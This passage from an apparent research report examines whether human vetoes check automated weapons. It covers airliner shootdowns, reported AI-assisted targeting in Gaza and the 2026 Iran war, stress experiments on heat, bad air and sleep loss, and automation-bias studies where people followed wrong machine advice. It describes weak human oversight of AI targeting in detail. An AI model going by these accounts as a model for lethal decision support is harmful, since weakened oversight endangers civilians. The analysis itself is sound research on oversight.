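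This explanation comes from Iran, whose forces fired the missile. Iran International's *Ukrainian Flight Shot Down As Misidentified Target, Iran Final Report Claims* says that the final report, published in March 2021, still attributed the disaster to an air-defence unit's misidentification. In the foreword to the Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752*, Prime Minister Justin Trudeau says that Iran admitted firing the missile only after Canada had announced it. The alignment error fits the numbers, but outsiders have less reason to trust Iran's claim that a call to command went unanswered, because that claim puts most of the blame on one operator.

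### AI-assisted targeting in Gaza

An air-defence crew has little time to decide whether to fire because something seems to be flying towards it. But when software suggests buildings or people to bomb, the army using it can usually choose how long a person spends checking each one.

Abraham (2024), in *Lavender*, reported for the Israeli magazine +972 that the Israeli army had used an AI system called Lavender to mark tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspected militants. His sources were anonymous. One of them, quoted in Longreads' *Lavender* (2024), said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was a man. He said that people often served only as a "rubber stamp". In another passage, quoted by Common Dreams, a source called "B." described a check of "just a few seconds".

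According to an opinion column in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024), the Israeli military replied that the computer's data is only advisory and that people still make the key decisions. That reply is consistent with the 20-second figure, since a person can make a final decision in that time. +972 Magazine also says that Israel was not relying on fully autonomous weapons. It attributes the figure to "intelligence officers", while the original passage cites only one source. The figure may describe common practice or the habits of a few people during the first weeks of the war.

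The Inquirer also repeats +972's claim that Lavender was wrong about 10% of the time. Its examples include a man with the same name as a Hamas member and someone who had inherited a militant's phone number. Checking that the target is male would not catch either error. If these accounts are accurate, the reviewer's veto could stop only a small share of the system's errors, and more time would help only if he used it to examine the underlying intelligence. According to Abraham, officers were not required to do this.

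On this account, the reviewers had the authority to refuse but lacked time, information and encouragement to doubt. They lacked time largely because the army chose to add thousands of junior suspects to the target list, which meant far more decisions for the same kind of reviewer. Fortune (2024) explains that the army had previously allowed such assassinations only after a thorough assessment had identified a senior Hamas operative.

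### AI-assisted targeting in the 2026 Iran war

Officials have confirmed that the United States used AI in its 2026 war with Iran, but have said much less about how. On 11 March Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said his forces were using a "variety" of AI tools to sift data. Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets* notes that he did not name them. According to RTÉ, he said that people would always decide what to shoot and when, but that AI could reduce tasks from hours or days to seconds. A Central Command spokesman told reporters that the tools do not make targeting decisions, according to Jewish World Review's *War Games*.

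The main system is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines satellite images, drone video, intercepted signals and other data. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, says the system helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war on Iran, ten times what was possible before. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets hit by American forces in the first 38 days.

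The evidence for the role of Claude, a language model made by the American company Anthropic, comes from press reports. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* cites the Guardian and the Washington Post for the report that Claude was part of Maven. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) stresses that Claude was one piece of a much larger targeting system, and presents how fast that system makes the military work as the greater concern.

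Critics blame overreliance on AI for strikes that destroyed civilian buildings. The New York Times and other news organisations documented the destruction, but that does not show what caused any particular error, since a person working from an outdated map could choose the same wrong building. The White House maintained that everything struck was a legitimate military target.

No published figure for Iran is comparable to the 20 seconds reported from Gaza. Thirteen thousand targets in 38 days is about 340 a day, but planners may have examined many of them months earlier, and many teams can work at once. If the number of reviewers did not grow as fast as the number of targets, each target got less attention. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the London defence institute RUSI, warns that armed forces may trade human consideration for speed as such AI tools become routine. If Cooper is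 right, the people approving strikes in Iran had the authority they needed, but it is still unknown whether they had enough time and information, or were sceptical enough.

### The times when people held fire

An accident inquiry can establish a great deal about one event. Fogarty's team found that the reported descent was false by comparing the crew's memories with recordings accurate to the second. But it could not determine which buttons Rogers and his advisers pressed at their displays, and Iran did not supply the airliner's flight recorder. The investigators in all these cases also worked for governments that had a stake in the findings.

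Inquiries cannot show how often a veto works, because they begin after an aircraft has been shot down. Estimating the share of mistaken shots that people stop would require a count of every time a system labelled a friendly or civilian aircraft as a target and its crew refused to fire. Nobody seems to have published such a count. Hawley mentions only anecdotal reports of close calls in 1991, without saying whether an operator or luck prevented the shots.

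Accident records include a few examples of restraint. On 2 July 1988, the day before the Vincennes fired, USS Halsey warned off an Iranian F-14 that seemed threatening, without having to shoot. Rogers held fire at 20 miles, but this is documented only because he fired two minutes later. FlightGlobal reports that four other flights took off from Tehran after the launcher had moved and before flight 752. The launcher's crew may have judged them correctly or never considered them as targets.

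USS Sides is the best comparison because its crew watched the same airliner as the Vincennes and judged it harmless. Its instruments showed the same air-traffic code and the same climb. However, the Sides was about 18 miles away and did not seem to be the airliner's target. The correct judgement was possible with the equipment of the time, but it may have been much easier for a crew who did not think their lives were in danger.

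Holding fire can also be a mistake. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft attacked the American frigate USS Stark in error, and the Navy then told commanders in the Gulf that they did not have to be shot at before firing. Rogers was acting under those revised rules. After the F/A-18 loss in 2003, the Air Force barred Patriot batteries from firing, even in self-defence, without its specific approval. Hawley thinks this effectively took Patriot out of the war, because ballistic missiles often arrive before anyone can obtain approval. No more missiles came, so the restriction was never tested in an attack.

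## Experiments on heat, bad air, sleep loss and isolation

Accident investigators study people who were hot, tired and frightened at the same time, so they can rarely tell which condition impaired them. Experimenters can change one condition and hold the rest steady, and have done so many times for heat and fairly often for bad air and sleep loss. Fear and isolation are harder to study, because nobody can ethically make volunteers believe they are about to die.

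A stressor can damage a veto by making an officer worse at telling a false alarm from a real attack, or by changing how willing he is to fire, whatever the evidence. The officer in the earlier example stops 60% of false launches and 30% of warranted ones. Under signal detection theory, the standard statistical model of such judgements, he would stop about 52% and 37% if his ability to tell the two apart were halved. If he kept that ability but became readier to fire, he might stop 40% and 15%. The second change does more harm when a false launch is much worse than a blocked warranted one, but nearly all the experiments measure the ability to tell false alarms from real attacks.

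### Heat

*Effects of hot and cold temperature exposure on performance* (Pilcher, Nadler and Busch, 2002) combined 22 experiments with 317 participants. It measured heat by wet bulb globe temperature (WBGT), an index that accounts for humidity. Below about 27°C, heat made almost no difference. Between 27°C and 32°C, average scores fell by 0.19 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's scores normally vary), and above 32°C they fell by 0.38.

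Pilcher and colleagues call the last figure a 14.88% decrement, meaning that the average person in the heat scored about 15 percentile points below the median for people in comfort, at about the 35th percentile. This is a moderate loss, not a 15% drop in performance. B-59 was probably in this hottest band, since even fairly dry air reaches it at 45°C.

*A Meta-Analysis of Performance Response Under Thermal Stressors* (Hancock, Ross and Szalma, 2007) covered 49 publications, more than Pilcher's analysis, and found a larger average loss in performance from heat, 0.29 standard deviations compared with Pilcher's 0.15. The two analyses agree more closely about which tasks people do worse on. In the table, a minus sign means worse performance than at a comfortable temperature.

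| Type of task | Pilcher and colleagues, above about 27°C WBGT | Hancock and colleagues, above about 31°C WBGT, without outlying studies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attention and perception | −0.36 | −0.29 |
| Reaction time | −0.06 | – |
| Arithmetic | −0.36 | – |
| Reasoning, learning and memory | +0.04 | +0.03 (all cognitive tasks) |
| Control of movement | – | −0.33 |

Heat therefore seems more likely to make an officer miss a reading than to make him reason badly about one he has noticed. A 1958 experiment by Bursill, which both analyses include, found that people in hot, humid air noticed less at the edges of their vision. Hancock and colleagues explain such results by competition for attention. A person under stress at first copes by concentrating on the main task, but as the stress grows, dealing with the discomfort takes attention from the task. In severe heat, people's accuracy also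 fell much more (−0.38) than their speed (−0.08), so a colleague watching them might see no sign of trouble.

But the evidence on reasoning is weak. Pilcher's figures for arithmetic and for reasoning in the heat each come from two studies. Hancock and colleagues found a large loss on cognitive tasks in *moderate* heat (−0.60) and none in severe heat. This makes little physiological sense and probably reflects differences between the experiments. Above 35°C on a related index, individual results ranged from a very large loss to a very large improvement.

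The results may vary partly because room temperature is a poor guide to body temperature. Hancock and Vasmatzidis (2003), in *Effects of heat stress on cognitive performance*, concluded that mental performance seems to follow deep body temperature, but that nobody yet understood enough to set a generally acceptable exposure limit. According to *Shifting focus*, a review of how people adapt to heat, performance tends to improve slightly until core temperature reaches about 38.5°C, then levels off, and declines above about 39°C, with complex tasks affected first. In the pilot study *The potential efficacy of continuous plantar foot cooling during relatively mild simulated occupational heat stress*, an hour of arm exercise in the heat raised core temperature by only 0.2°C and left most mental abilities unchanged, which fits this pattern.

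In Pilcher's analysis, performance fell by 0.29 standard deviations among people who had spent an hour or more in the heat before starting a task, and by 0.05 among those who started at once. Performance also fell more on short tasks than on long ones, perhaps because people adjust as they go. An officer who responds to an alarm after hours on a hot watch has both disadvantages, because the task is short and new and follows long exposure to heat.

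Newer experiments have found effects at milder temperatures. Zhou, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Assessment of Physiological and Neural Changes Underlying Cognitive Performance after Heat Stress*, had 30 healthy young adults in Shanghai sit for two hours at 32°C and, on another day, at 22°C. In the heat, their processing speed fell by 13.6% and their self-rated distress rose by 27.3%. They also did 3.4% worse on the Stroop test, in which people must name the colour of a word's letters and ignore the colour the word spells. The test measures response inhibition, the ability to hold back an automatic response.

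The hot room was at about 26°C WBGT by Pilcher's formula, within the range where the older studies found almost no effect. Zhou's volunteers knew when they were hot, which may have affected how hard they tried. Response inhibition is closer to a veto than most of the abilities tested, but the 3.4% change was small.

Studies of firefighters come closer to real working conditions. *Do extreme temperatures affect cognition?*, a short review, describes an indoor firefighting exercise at three levels of heat, after which participants added each number they heard to the one before it. Their accuracy fell in all three conditions, and fell most at 35–37°C. Exertion may explain part of the decline, because accuracy fell even in the coolest condition. Other firefighter studies in the review had different results.

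### Carbon dioxide

Carbon dioxide builds up wherever people breathe in a closed space. Outdoor air contains a little over 400 parts per million (ppm), and the US workplace limit is 5,000 ppm, or 0.5%. According to *Submarine medicine as an analog for spaceflight*, 0.5% is also the normal level on a submarine, and it can rise to 1.8% in an emergency.

Two much-cited experiments suggested that these levels are far too high for good judgement. Both used the Strategic Management Simulation, which scores nine aspects of complex decision-making. Students did worse at 2,500 ppm or below (Satish and colleagues, 2012), and office workers did worse at about 950 ppm, a level common in stuffy meeting rooms (Allen and colleagues, 2016). Later experiments with the same test mostly did not confirm these results. *Effects of acute exposures to carbon dioxide on decision making and cognition* (Scully, Basner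 and colleagues, 2019) reports one of them, done for NASA, and reviews the others.

| Experiment | Volunteers | Carbon dioxide (ppm) | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Satish | College-age students | Up to 2,500 | Worse decisions |
| Allen | Professional employees | From about 950 | Worse decisions |
| Rodeheffer | 36 US Navy submariners | 600, 2,500 and 15,000 | No significant difference |
| Scully | 22 astronaut-like adults | 600, 1,200, 2,500 and 5,000 | Worse at 1,200, but mostly normal or better above that |
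| Zhang, pure gas | College students | 1,000, 3,000 and 5,000 | No significant difference on other mental tests |
| Zhang, gas from people's breath | College students | 3,000 and 5,000 | Worse on other mental tests |

Scully's result is the most puzzling. Neither the volunteers nor the staff testing them knew the concentration of carbon dioxide in the chamber. Eight of the nine decision scores were lower at 1,200 ppm than at 600, by about as much as in the experiments of Satish and Allen. But at 2,500 and 5,000 ppm most scores returned to normal, and a few rose above it. If carbon dioxide had caused the first drop, the scores should have fallen further at 5,000 ppm, about four times the concentration.

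In Zhang's experiments, pure carbon dioxide from a cylinder did no measurable harm. When people's own breath supplies the carbon dioxide, the air also fills with other substances their bodies give off, and these may cause the harm. That cannot explain all the results, since Satish's findings, like Scully's at 1,200 ppm, came from tests of carbon dioxide itself.

The volunteers also differed, because the Navy selects submariners for their ability to work well under strain, and they are used to high levels of the gas. Scully and colleagues think such differences and unnoticed stressors probably explain the conflicting results. Chance may also have contributed, because 22 people are too few to detect a small effect reliably or to rule out a false one. *Submarine Indoor Air Quality and Crew Health* similarly attributes the submariners' results to adaptation or to other pollutants that had confounded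 the office studies.

On the lower reading of Arkhipov's figure, the air in the Soviet submarines contained 1.2% carbon dioxide (12,000 ppm), a level Rodeheffer's submariners tolerated with no measurable loss of performance. On the higher reading, the level was well above those in all these tests, and older studies did find impaired thinking at very high concentrations. The crews also breathed bad air for much longer than the volunteers did. Scully's volunteers took the decision test after half an hour in the chamber, and the researchers want longer trials.

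### Sleep loss and combined stress

Researchers long had trouble showing in the laboratory that tired officers make bad decisions. In *The Impact of Sleep Deprivation on Decision Making*, Harrison and Horne (2000) found that short-term sleep loss does little harm on complex tasks with clear rules and one right answer, apparently because people find them interesting and try harder. It impairs people when they must deal with the unexpected, revise a plan, ignore distractions or communicate well. Few experiments had tested realistic decisions like those a commander makes.

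Shooting tests show the same contrast. After 90 hours without sleep, a soldier can group his shots on a fixed target as tightly as when rested, but if targets pop up in random places, his score drops below 10% of normal.

Washington State University's *Research shows sleep loss impedes decision making in crisis* describes an experiment on why tired people do so much worse in real emergencies than in laboratories. It compared volunteers who had been awake for 62 hours with others who had slept. Both groups learned by trial and error which numbers to respond to and which to ignore. The experimenters then reversed the rule without telling them. The rested volunteers soon worked out the change, but most of the sleepless ones did not.

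Sleep loss may harm a crew's ability to refuse a launch more than its ability to carry one out. Checking a launch code and turning a key follow clear rules, and a tired crew can probably still do both well. Noticing that the evidence no longer supports the launch requires the crew to revise its judgment, and sleep loss impairs that kind of revision.

Field exercises add hunger, physical work and psychological pressure. Harris Lieberman, a US Army psychologist, has tested soldiers in several of them. After four days of sustained operations, their vigilance, reaction time, short-term memory and mood were significantly worse, according to *Effects of β‐alanine supplementation on physical performance, cognition, endocrine function, and inflammation*. In a 2009 study, Lieberman and colleagues tested 15 men within two hours of their last field exercise at the Army's Ranger School, then after 48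 hours' rest, and again 108 days later. *A systematic review of resilient performance in defence and security settings* reports that their mental performance improved over time. Only eight men returned for the last test, and practice on the tests may have contributed to the improvement.

In field studies of this kind, soldiers face all the stressors at once, so researchers cannot tell how much each one contributed. *Understanding stressors in combination* cites one attempt to separate them, in which going without sleep during survival training harmed thinking more than going without food. Lack of food also weakens response inhibition, among other effects. Researchers know much less about whether the effects of combined stressors add up, multiply or partly cancel.

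### Isolation and confinement

Researchers have studied long confinement in Antarctic stations, submarines and mock spacecraft. People who winter in Antarctica often report poor sleep, irritability and lapses of concentration. The review *Submarine Indoor Air Quality and Crew Health* reports that isolation, fatigue and noise on submarine patrols reduce vigilance and the ability to plan and control one's actions. Experienced submariners nevertheless rate their own health and vitality at least as highly as the general population does, presumably because those who cope badly leave the service.

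The longest simulation was Mars-500, in which six men spent 520 days in a sealed mock spacecraft in Moscow. One developed lasting insomnia and often did poorly on alertness tests. The crew reported conflicts with mission control about five times as often as conflicts with each other. Six men are too few to generalise from, but a crew that resents its headquarters might give less weight to an instruction to wait.

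None of these studies closely matches the isolation of an officer deciding on a launch. The volunteers were confined for months and could usually talk to somebody outside. On B-59, nobody could tell the officers whether war had begun. Missing information affects even a calm, well-rested person's decision, and studies of loneliness or boredom do not measure that effect.

### Fear and time pressure

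In 1981 the organisation theorists Barry Staw, Lance Sandelands and Jane Dutton proposed the threat-rigidity thesis, which holds that people and organisations under threat take in less information, concentrate control in fewer hands and fall back on what they know best. This can help if the threat is familiar, because the practised response is probably right, but it can be disastrous in a new kind of situation.

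The thesis predicts that frightened people will do what they have practised, not that they will necessarily fire. Patriot crews had learned to engage early and trust the system, so rigidity would make them more likely to shoot. Officers who had spent years comparing a warning display with raw sensor data might keep doing that instead. The concentration of control is harder to fix by training, because when a commander consults fewer people, fewer have a chance to object.

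In a laboratory experiment, the psychologist Giora Keinan gave 101 students decision problems on a computer and threatened some of them with electric shocks. The threatened students more often answered before looking at all the options, which psychologists call premature closure, and they searched the options less systematically. Keinan set no time limit, so a deadline could not have caused this. An officer who does face a deadline has even more reason to stop looking early.

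### The Navy's research after the Vincennes

McCarthy, Johnston and Paris explain that the US Navy set up the largest programme on this problem, Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS), after the attacks involving the Vincennes and the Stark. Researchers put teams through simulated air-defence scenarios and varied the workload and how ambiguous the aircraft were.

Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996), in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system*, found that existing displays served even experienced officers badly, and that officers periodically lost track of what was happening. They built a prototype to support experts both when they recognise a familiar pattern and when they build an explanation and check it against the evidence. Eight expert teams worked with and without the prototype. With it, they identified more of the important contacts early,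 needed fewer messages to clarify the situation and took more defensive actions against imminent threats.

The Vincennes crew failed to check their explanation against the evidence, so a display that encourages such checking seems to address the right problem. But more defensive action is an improvement only if the threats are real. None of the three results shows how many harmless aircraft the teams spared, even though the failure to spare one had prompted the programme.

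The programme also trained teams. In one experiment, Elliot Entin and Daniel Serfaty taught teams of naval officers to recognise rising stress and pass on information before anyone asked for it, and these teams performed better than untrained ones. McCarthy and colleagues describe a self-paced trainer for use aboard ship, which became more attractive as budgets and crews shrank. Johnston, Paris and Smith report in *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training on Team Decision Making* that after seven years the researchers were still planning how to test displays and training together.

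### Willingness to fire or to refuse

The best evidence on willingness to shoot comes from police. *The Anxiety Bias* describes an experiment in which 36 experienced officers watched life-size films of suspects who either drew a gun or surrendered. Each officer completed 48 trials in a calm condition and 48 in an anxious one, in which an air cannon fired plastic balls at his legs when the suspect shot. Officers were more inclined to shoot when anxious, including at suspects who were surrendering. This is a change in willingness, but the task required a very fast response, whereas a launch officer has minutes.

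Heat may also make people more aggressive. In *Aggression of police officers as a function of temperature*, officers using a firearms simulator were tenser in the heat, thought worse of the offender and behaved more aggressively. Physical effort seems to have the opposite effect. In two experiments with 40 police patrols, officers who had just exerted themselves underestimated the danger and were less likely to shoot. The two results together don't fit a simple rule that stress makes people more likely to shoot.

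A study of more than 10 million arrests in Texas also suggests that the effect of heat depends on the job. The Psychologist reports that hot weather was linked to changed decisions in some criminal justice roles, with judges giving longer sentences and police making fewer arrests for each reported crime. Such data can show a pattern across years of real decisions, but the police may have made fewer arrests because they preferred to stay out of the sun.

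Other studies have measured general appetite for risk. Scully's volunteers played a game that tests risk-taking, and the carbon dioxide level had no detectable effect on their results. *Ad libitum caffeine consumption, cognitive performance, and sleep in special forces soldiers* followed Israeli soldiers through a 96-hour exercise and included a questionnaire on taking risks. Neither measure involved deciding whether to stop a weapon.

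Researchers have studied the refusal of orders even less. The closest test was probably a Norwegian study that Rolf Larsen published in 2001. Cadets who had slept very little for days were ordered to fire at what they expected to be dummies. The researchers had put real people in the target area and secretly made the weapons safe. More than half the cadets pulled the trigger. Some may not have noticed the people, while others may have noticed and obeyed anyway, which is a very different failure. It is also unclear how many rested cadets would have fired.

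None of these experiments measured whether heat, bad air, sleep loss or isolation changes an officer's willingness to veto a nuclear launch. Claims that a hot, tired officer will be too ready or too afraid to fire are extrapolations from police work or tests of attention.

### From volunteers to officers under attack

Volunteers know that they are safe. Zhou's volunteers could leave at any time, a physician waited outside the room, and the researchers would have ended the session if anyone had become confused. Hancock and colleagues note that review boards have grown less willing to allow dangerous exposures, so much of the evidence on extreme heat is decades old. Laboratory experiments therefore probably understate the effects of the worst conditions.

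The experiments could overstate the effects of milder conditions. A student doing sums on a phone has little reason to fight off discomfort, but an officer who thinks that millions of lives depend on him will try very hard to do so. Harrison and Horne found that interest and effort can hide the effects of short sleep loss, and Hancock and colleagues cite evidence that fear reduces the pain people feel from heat. Military crews are also selected, trained and used to their surroundings. These advantages probably help more with familiar procedures than with an alarm unlike any the crews have practised.

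Most experiments also test people one at a time on problems whose right answer the experimenter knows. A launch decision involves several people who influence one another and who may have no way to learn the right answer before they act. Laboratory results are still useful for deciding how to cool a control room or how long a watch should last, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often a crew would refuse to fire.

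The belief that one is under attack is the hardest condition to reproduce. A volunteer in a hot room is in some respects more like the crew of the Sides, who did not feel threatened by the airliner, than the crew of the Vincennes.

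## Experiments on people who supervise machines

An officer who is cool, rested and calm can still let a machine's mistake go through, because it is hard to watch a machine that is nearly always right. Psychologists have studied this difficulty since the 1940s. Many of their experiments measure how often people overrule wrong advice, which is closer to a veto than most of what studies of heat or sleep loss have tested.

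### Why a reliable machine is hard to watch

During the Second World War, British airmen who searched for submarines by radar missed more of them the longer they watched the screen. The psychologist Norman Mackworth reproduced the problem with a clock hand that moved in regular steps and occasionally jumped two steps at once. Volunteers watched it for two hours and pressed a key at each jump. They missed noticeably more jumps after the first half hour. This loss of attention while waiting for a rare signal is called vigilance decline. The hand jumped dozens of times in a session, while a nuclear warning officer may serve a whole career without a real attack.

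Lisanne Bainbridge, another British psychologist, described a related problem in her 1983 article "Ironies of Automation". Engineers automate whatever they can and leave operators to take over when the machine fails. The operators rarely practise the task, so their skill fades. They also lose situation awareness, an up-to-date understanding of what is going on, because the machine has been doing the work. As the machine improves, they become less prepared for the few hard cases still left to them.

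A machine's good record also makes people check it less. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review in which David Lyell and Enrico Coiera found that people made significantly more errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. Improving a warning system could therefore make its operators less likely to catch the errors that remain. The satellites Petrov monitored were still being tested in 1983, which may have made them easier to doubt.

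Automation bias causes two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on a machine's wrong advice without checking it, or despite evidence against it. For example, an officer might confirm an attack only because the computer shows one. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when an officer overlooks a real attack because his screen shows nothing.

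The default state may also matter. Kahn and colleagues note that people consistently blame harmful inaction less than harmful action. Officers who share this attitude may find it easier to go along with a machine's mistake under a veto rule than under an authorisation rule, but this is an inference, because none of the experiments below compared the two rules.

### Simulated flights

The psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier ran much of the early research on automation bias with their colleague Mark Burdick. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew a simple simulated aircraft. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while responding to 100 events on gauges and a map. Half the students also had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. It missed six events and gave a wrong instruction on six others.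 The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 (41%) of the six events it failed to announce, while students without it missed an average of 0.18 (3%). Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 (65%) of its six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six, although the evidence against each one was on the same screen. For a veto to work, the person holding it needs independent information, as the earlier cases showed, and must also check it.

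The aid announced 94% of events, but the students guessed about 81%, so overrating the aid was not why they obeyed it. Those who felt that it had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds. Reminding people that a machine is fallible may do little good, because these students already underestimated it.

Students with the aid responded correctly to an average of 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for students without it. The aid alone was correct on 88, so the students supervising it added almost nothing. The higher average is a poor measure of success for nuclear warning, where the few errors that get through matter far more.

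In Skitka's study, the students stopped about 35% of wrong instructions and failed to carry out about 6% of correct ones. Under the earlier condition, if a false launch and a blocked warranted one were equally bad, a veto would be worth keeping even with supervisors this inattentive, until the chance that the machine was right passed about 85%. But a wrong button press had no consequences for the students, so their rates are a poor guide to a launch crew's.

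### Pairs, professionals and accountability

Nuclear forces rely heavily on having two people present. Skitka tested a version of this with 144 students, 48 of whom flew alone while the rest flew in pairs. The co-pilot helped watch the instruments while doing multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties. The second person made no significant difference to either kind of error.

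An experiment of this size could have missed a small benefit, but it would probably have detected one that halved the errors. A two-person rule still protects against a single malicious or panicking officer, though it offers much less protection when both officers believe the same screen.

Professional pilots make the same errors. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots fly simulated flights in an airline-type cockpit, with automation that sometimes failed. Telling pilots that they would have to account for their performance had no significant effect. However, pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors, perhaps because conscientious pilots tend to both feel accountable and check more. These findings weaken the argument that a human veto works because someone must answer for the decision, at least if that responsibility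 exists only on paper.

The pilots also tended to "remember" cues that had never appeared but would have confirmed the automation's output. An investigator who asks an officer why he trusted a warning may therefore hear about evidence that did not exist. Fogarty's team faced this problem with the Vincennes, whose crew remembered a descent that the recordings did not show.

Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed this research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They found that complacency, meaning too little checking of a machine, arises mainly when several tasks compete for a person's attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and practice alone does not eliminate it. Automation bias also affects experts, and it occurs in teams as well as individuals.

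Expertise can reduce the errors caused by wrong machine advice, but it does not eliminate them. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Wrong suggestions cut the accuracy of the least experienced radiologists from about 80% to 20%, and that of the most experienced from about 82% to 46%. The most experienced had also worked on thousands of real cases, which no nuclear warning officer has done.

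### How much to automate

A machine can gather information, analyse it, recommend an action or carry the action out. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined 18 experiments to see what happens as machines do more of this work. More automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but it also reduced people's situation awareness and made them worse at coping when the machine failed. The harm grew most clearly when the machine went from analysing information to choosing an action.

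For a nuclear command, this supports a system that shows which sensors have detected something over one that recommends a response. Someone who has to work out a response from the evidence stays familiar with it, whereas a recommendation lets him skip that step. Analysis also carries a risk, since "attack, high confidence" is nearly a recommendation if the response to an attack is already planned.

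Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such experiments can predict what happens in a complex workplace. They argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, and that researchers should study them directly and derive design principles from what they find. A nuclear command centre is the kind of workplace they mean. Their objection is a good reason not to assume that an effect measured in students using a joystick would be the same size in a command centre. The direction of the effect is more likely to carry over, since real pilots and radiologists made similar errors.

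### AI advice on friend or enemy

Two research groups have tested people on military identification tasks. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or not by the shape of its wings and tail. They then usually received advice from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

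Participants changed their answers 23% of the time. How often they switched on AI advice depended on how much they knew about AI. With other differences held constant, the predicted rate was 20% for those with the least background in AI, 25% for those with a little more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know. The differences are fairly small, and few participants knew much about AI.

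Changing an answer after getting advice was also reasonable for many participants. They got only 53% of the practice rounds right even with no time limit, which is hardly better than a coin toss. The study is therefore better evidence about who is easily persuaded than about who trusts a machine too much.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had attended university. They measured automation bias in the easier rounds, where the picture showed enough to check the advice. After adjusting for differences such as sex, age and practice scores, they estimated that the civilians would switch to a wrong AI answer about 18% of the time and the cadets about 8%.

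The paper's headline figures, 9.0% and 3.9%, are lower because they appear to be shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right. Even the higher figures understate the problem somewhat, because some participants had already chosen the wrong answer before the AI agreed with them and so had nothing to change.

Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested as when told that testing was still under way. The comparable civilians barely distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues think military training and teaching about AI may explain the cadets' better results, but admit that they can't prove it. The civilians answered in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and the cadets three years later. The cadets were also much better at the task, scoring 77% during practice compared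 with the civilians' 52%, although adjusting for this did not remove the difference in results.

The results are encouraging, but the conditions were mild. The cadets took part for very little course credit, nobody frightened them, and no lives depended on their answers.

### A robot that disagreed at random

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tried to make the stakes feel more serious by reminding volunteers that mistakes in a simulated drone war could kill children. In each of 12 rounds, a volunteer saw eight images for about two-thirds of a second each, every one marked with an enemy or ally symbol. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the volunteer had to recall whether it was an enemy or an ally. After a robot gave its opinion, the volunteer answered again and then decided whether to fire a missile.

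The robot described itself as fallible, and it agreed or disagreed with the volunteers' identifications at random. When it disagreed, the 135 volunteers in the laboratory changed their answer 58% of the time, and the 423 online did so 67% of the time. In those rounds, the laboratory group's accuracy fell from 72% to 54%, and the online group's from 65% to 41%. When the robot agreed, almost everyone kept their original answer.

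The robot's appearance mattered little. A life-sized robot in the room had no more influence than one on a screen. Online, volunteers changed their minds in 68% of disagreements with a talking humanoid and 65% of those with a plain machine that used a text box. They deferred more when they thought the robot was intelligent or when they had been unsure of their own answer.

Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust, and suggest that the volunteers might have inferred from the constant disagreement that the robot was faulty. That would have been difficult, because someone who is right 72% of the time would disagree with a robot that is right 90% of the time in about four rounds out of 12, and the random robot disagreed in about six. Nobody told the volunteers whether they or the robot had been right, so they had little chance of noticing the difference. Their mistake was to assume that the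 robot was competent before they had any evidence of it.

Volunteers who had first identified an ally were less likely to reverse their decision than those who had first identified an enemy, so the robot's advice was more likely to stop people from firing than to make them fire. This is mildly reassuring, but the volunteers had no reason to believe they would die if they waited, and that belief might remove the difference.

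| Experiment | Participants | What they could check the advice against | Wrong or random advice followed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skitka | Students with the aid, flying alone | Accurate gauges and a map | 65% |
| Holbrook, laboratory | 135 volunteers | Memory of a brief image | 58% |
| Holbrook, online | 423 volunteers | Memory of a brief image | 67% |
| Kahn, civilians | 702 young adults | A partly hidden aircraft and a guide to its features | 18% |
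| Kahn, cadets | 236 West Point cadets | A partly hidden aircraft and a guide to its features | 8% |

The percentages are not strictly comparable, but differences in evidence and workload probably explain some of the spread. Holbrook's volunteers had only their memory to rely on. Kahn's participants had visible evidence and only one task. Skitka's students had perfect evidence but were busy with a joystick. An officer in a warning centre could be in any of these positions, depending on whether he can see the raw sensor data and how much else he has to do.

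The spread makes the risk of an accidental launch hard to calculate. Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, propose using the event trees that engineers use for nuclear power stations. One branch would give the probability that operators check the source data and catch a false warning. If that probability could be anywhere from about 33% to 92%, as the table might suggest, the calculated risk of a missed error varies by a factor of about eight.

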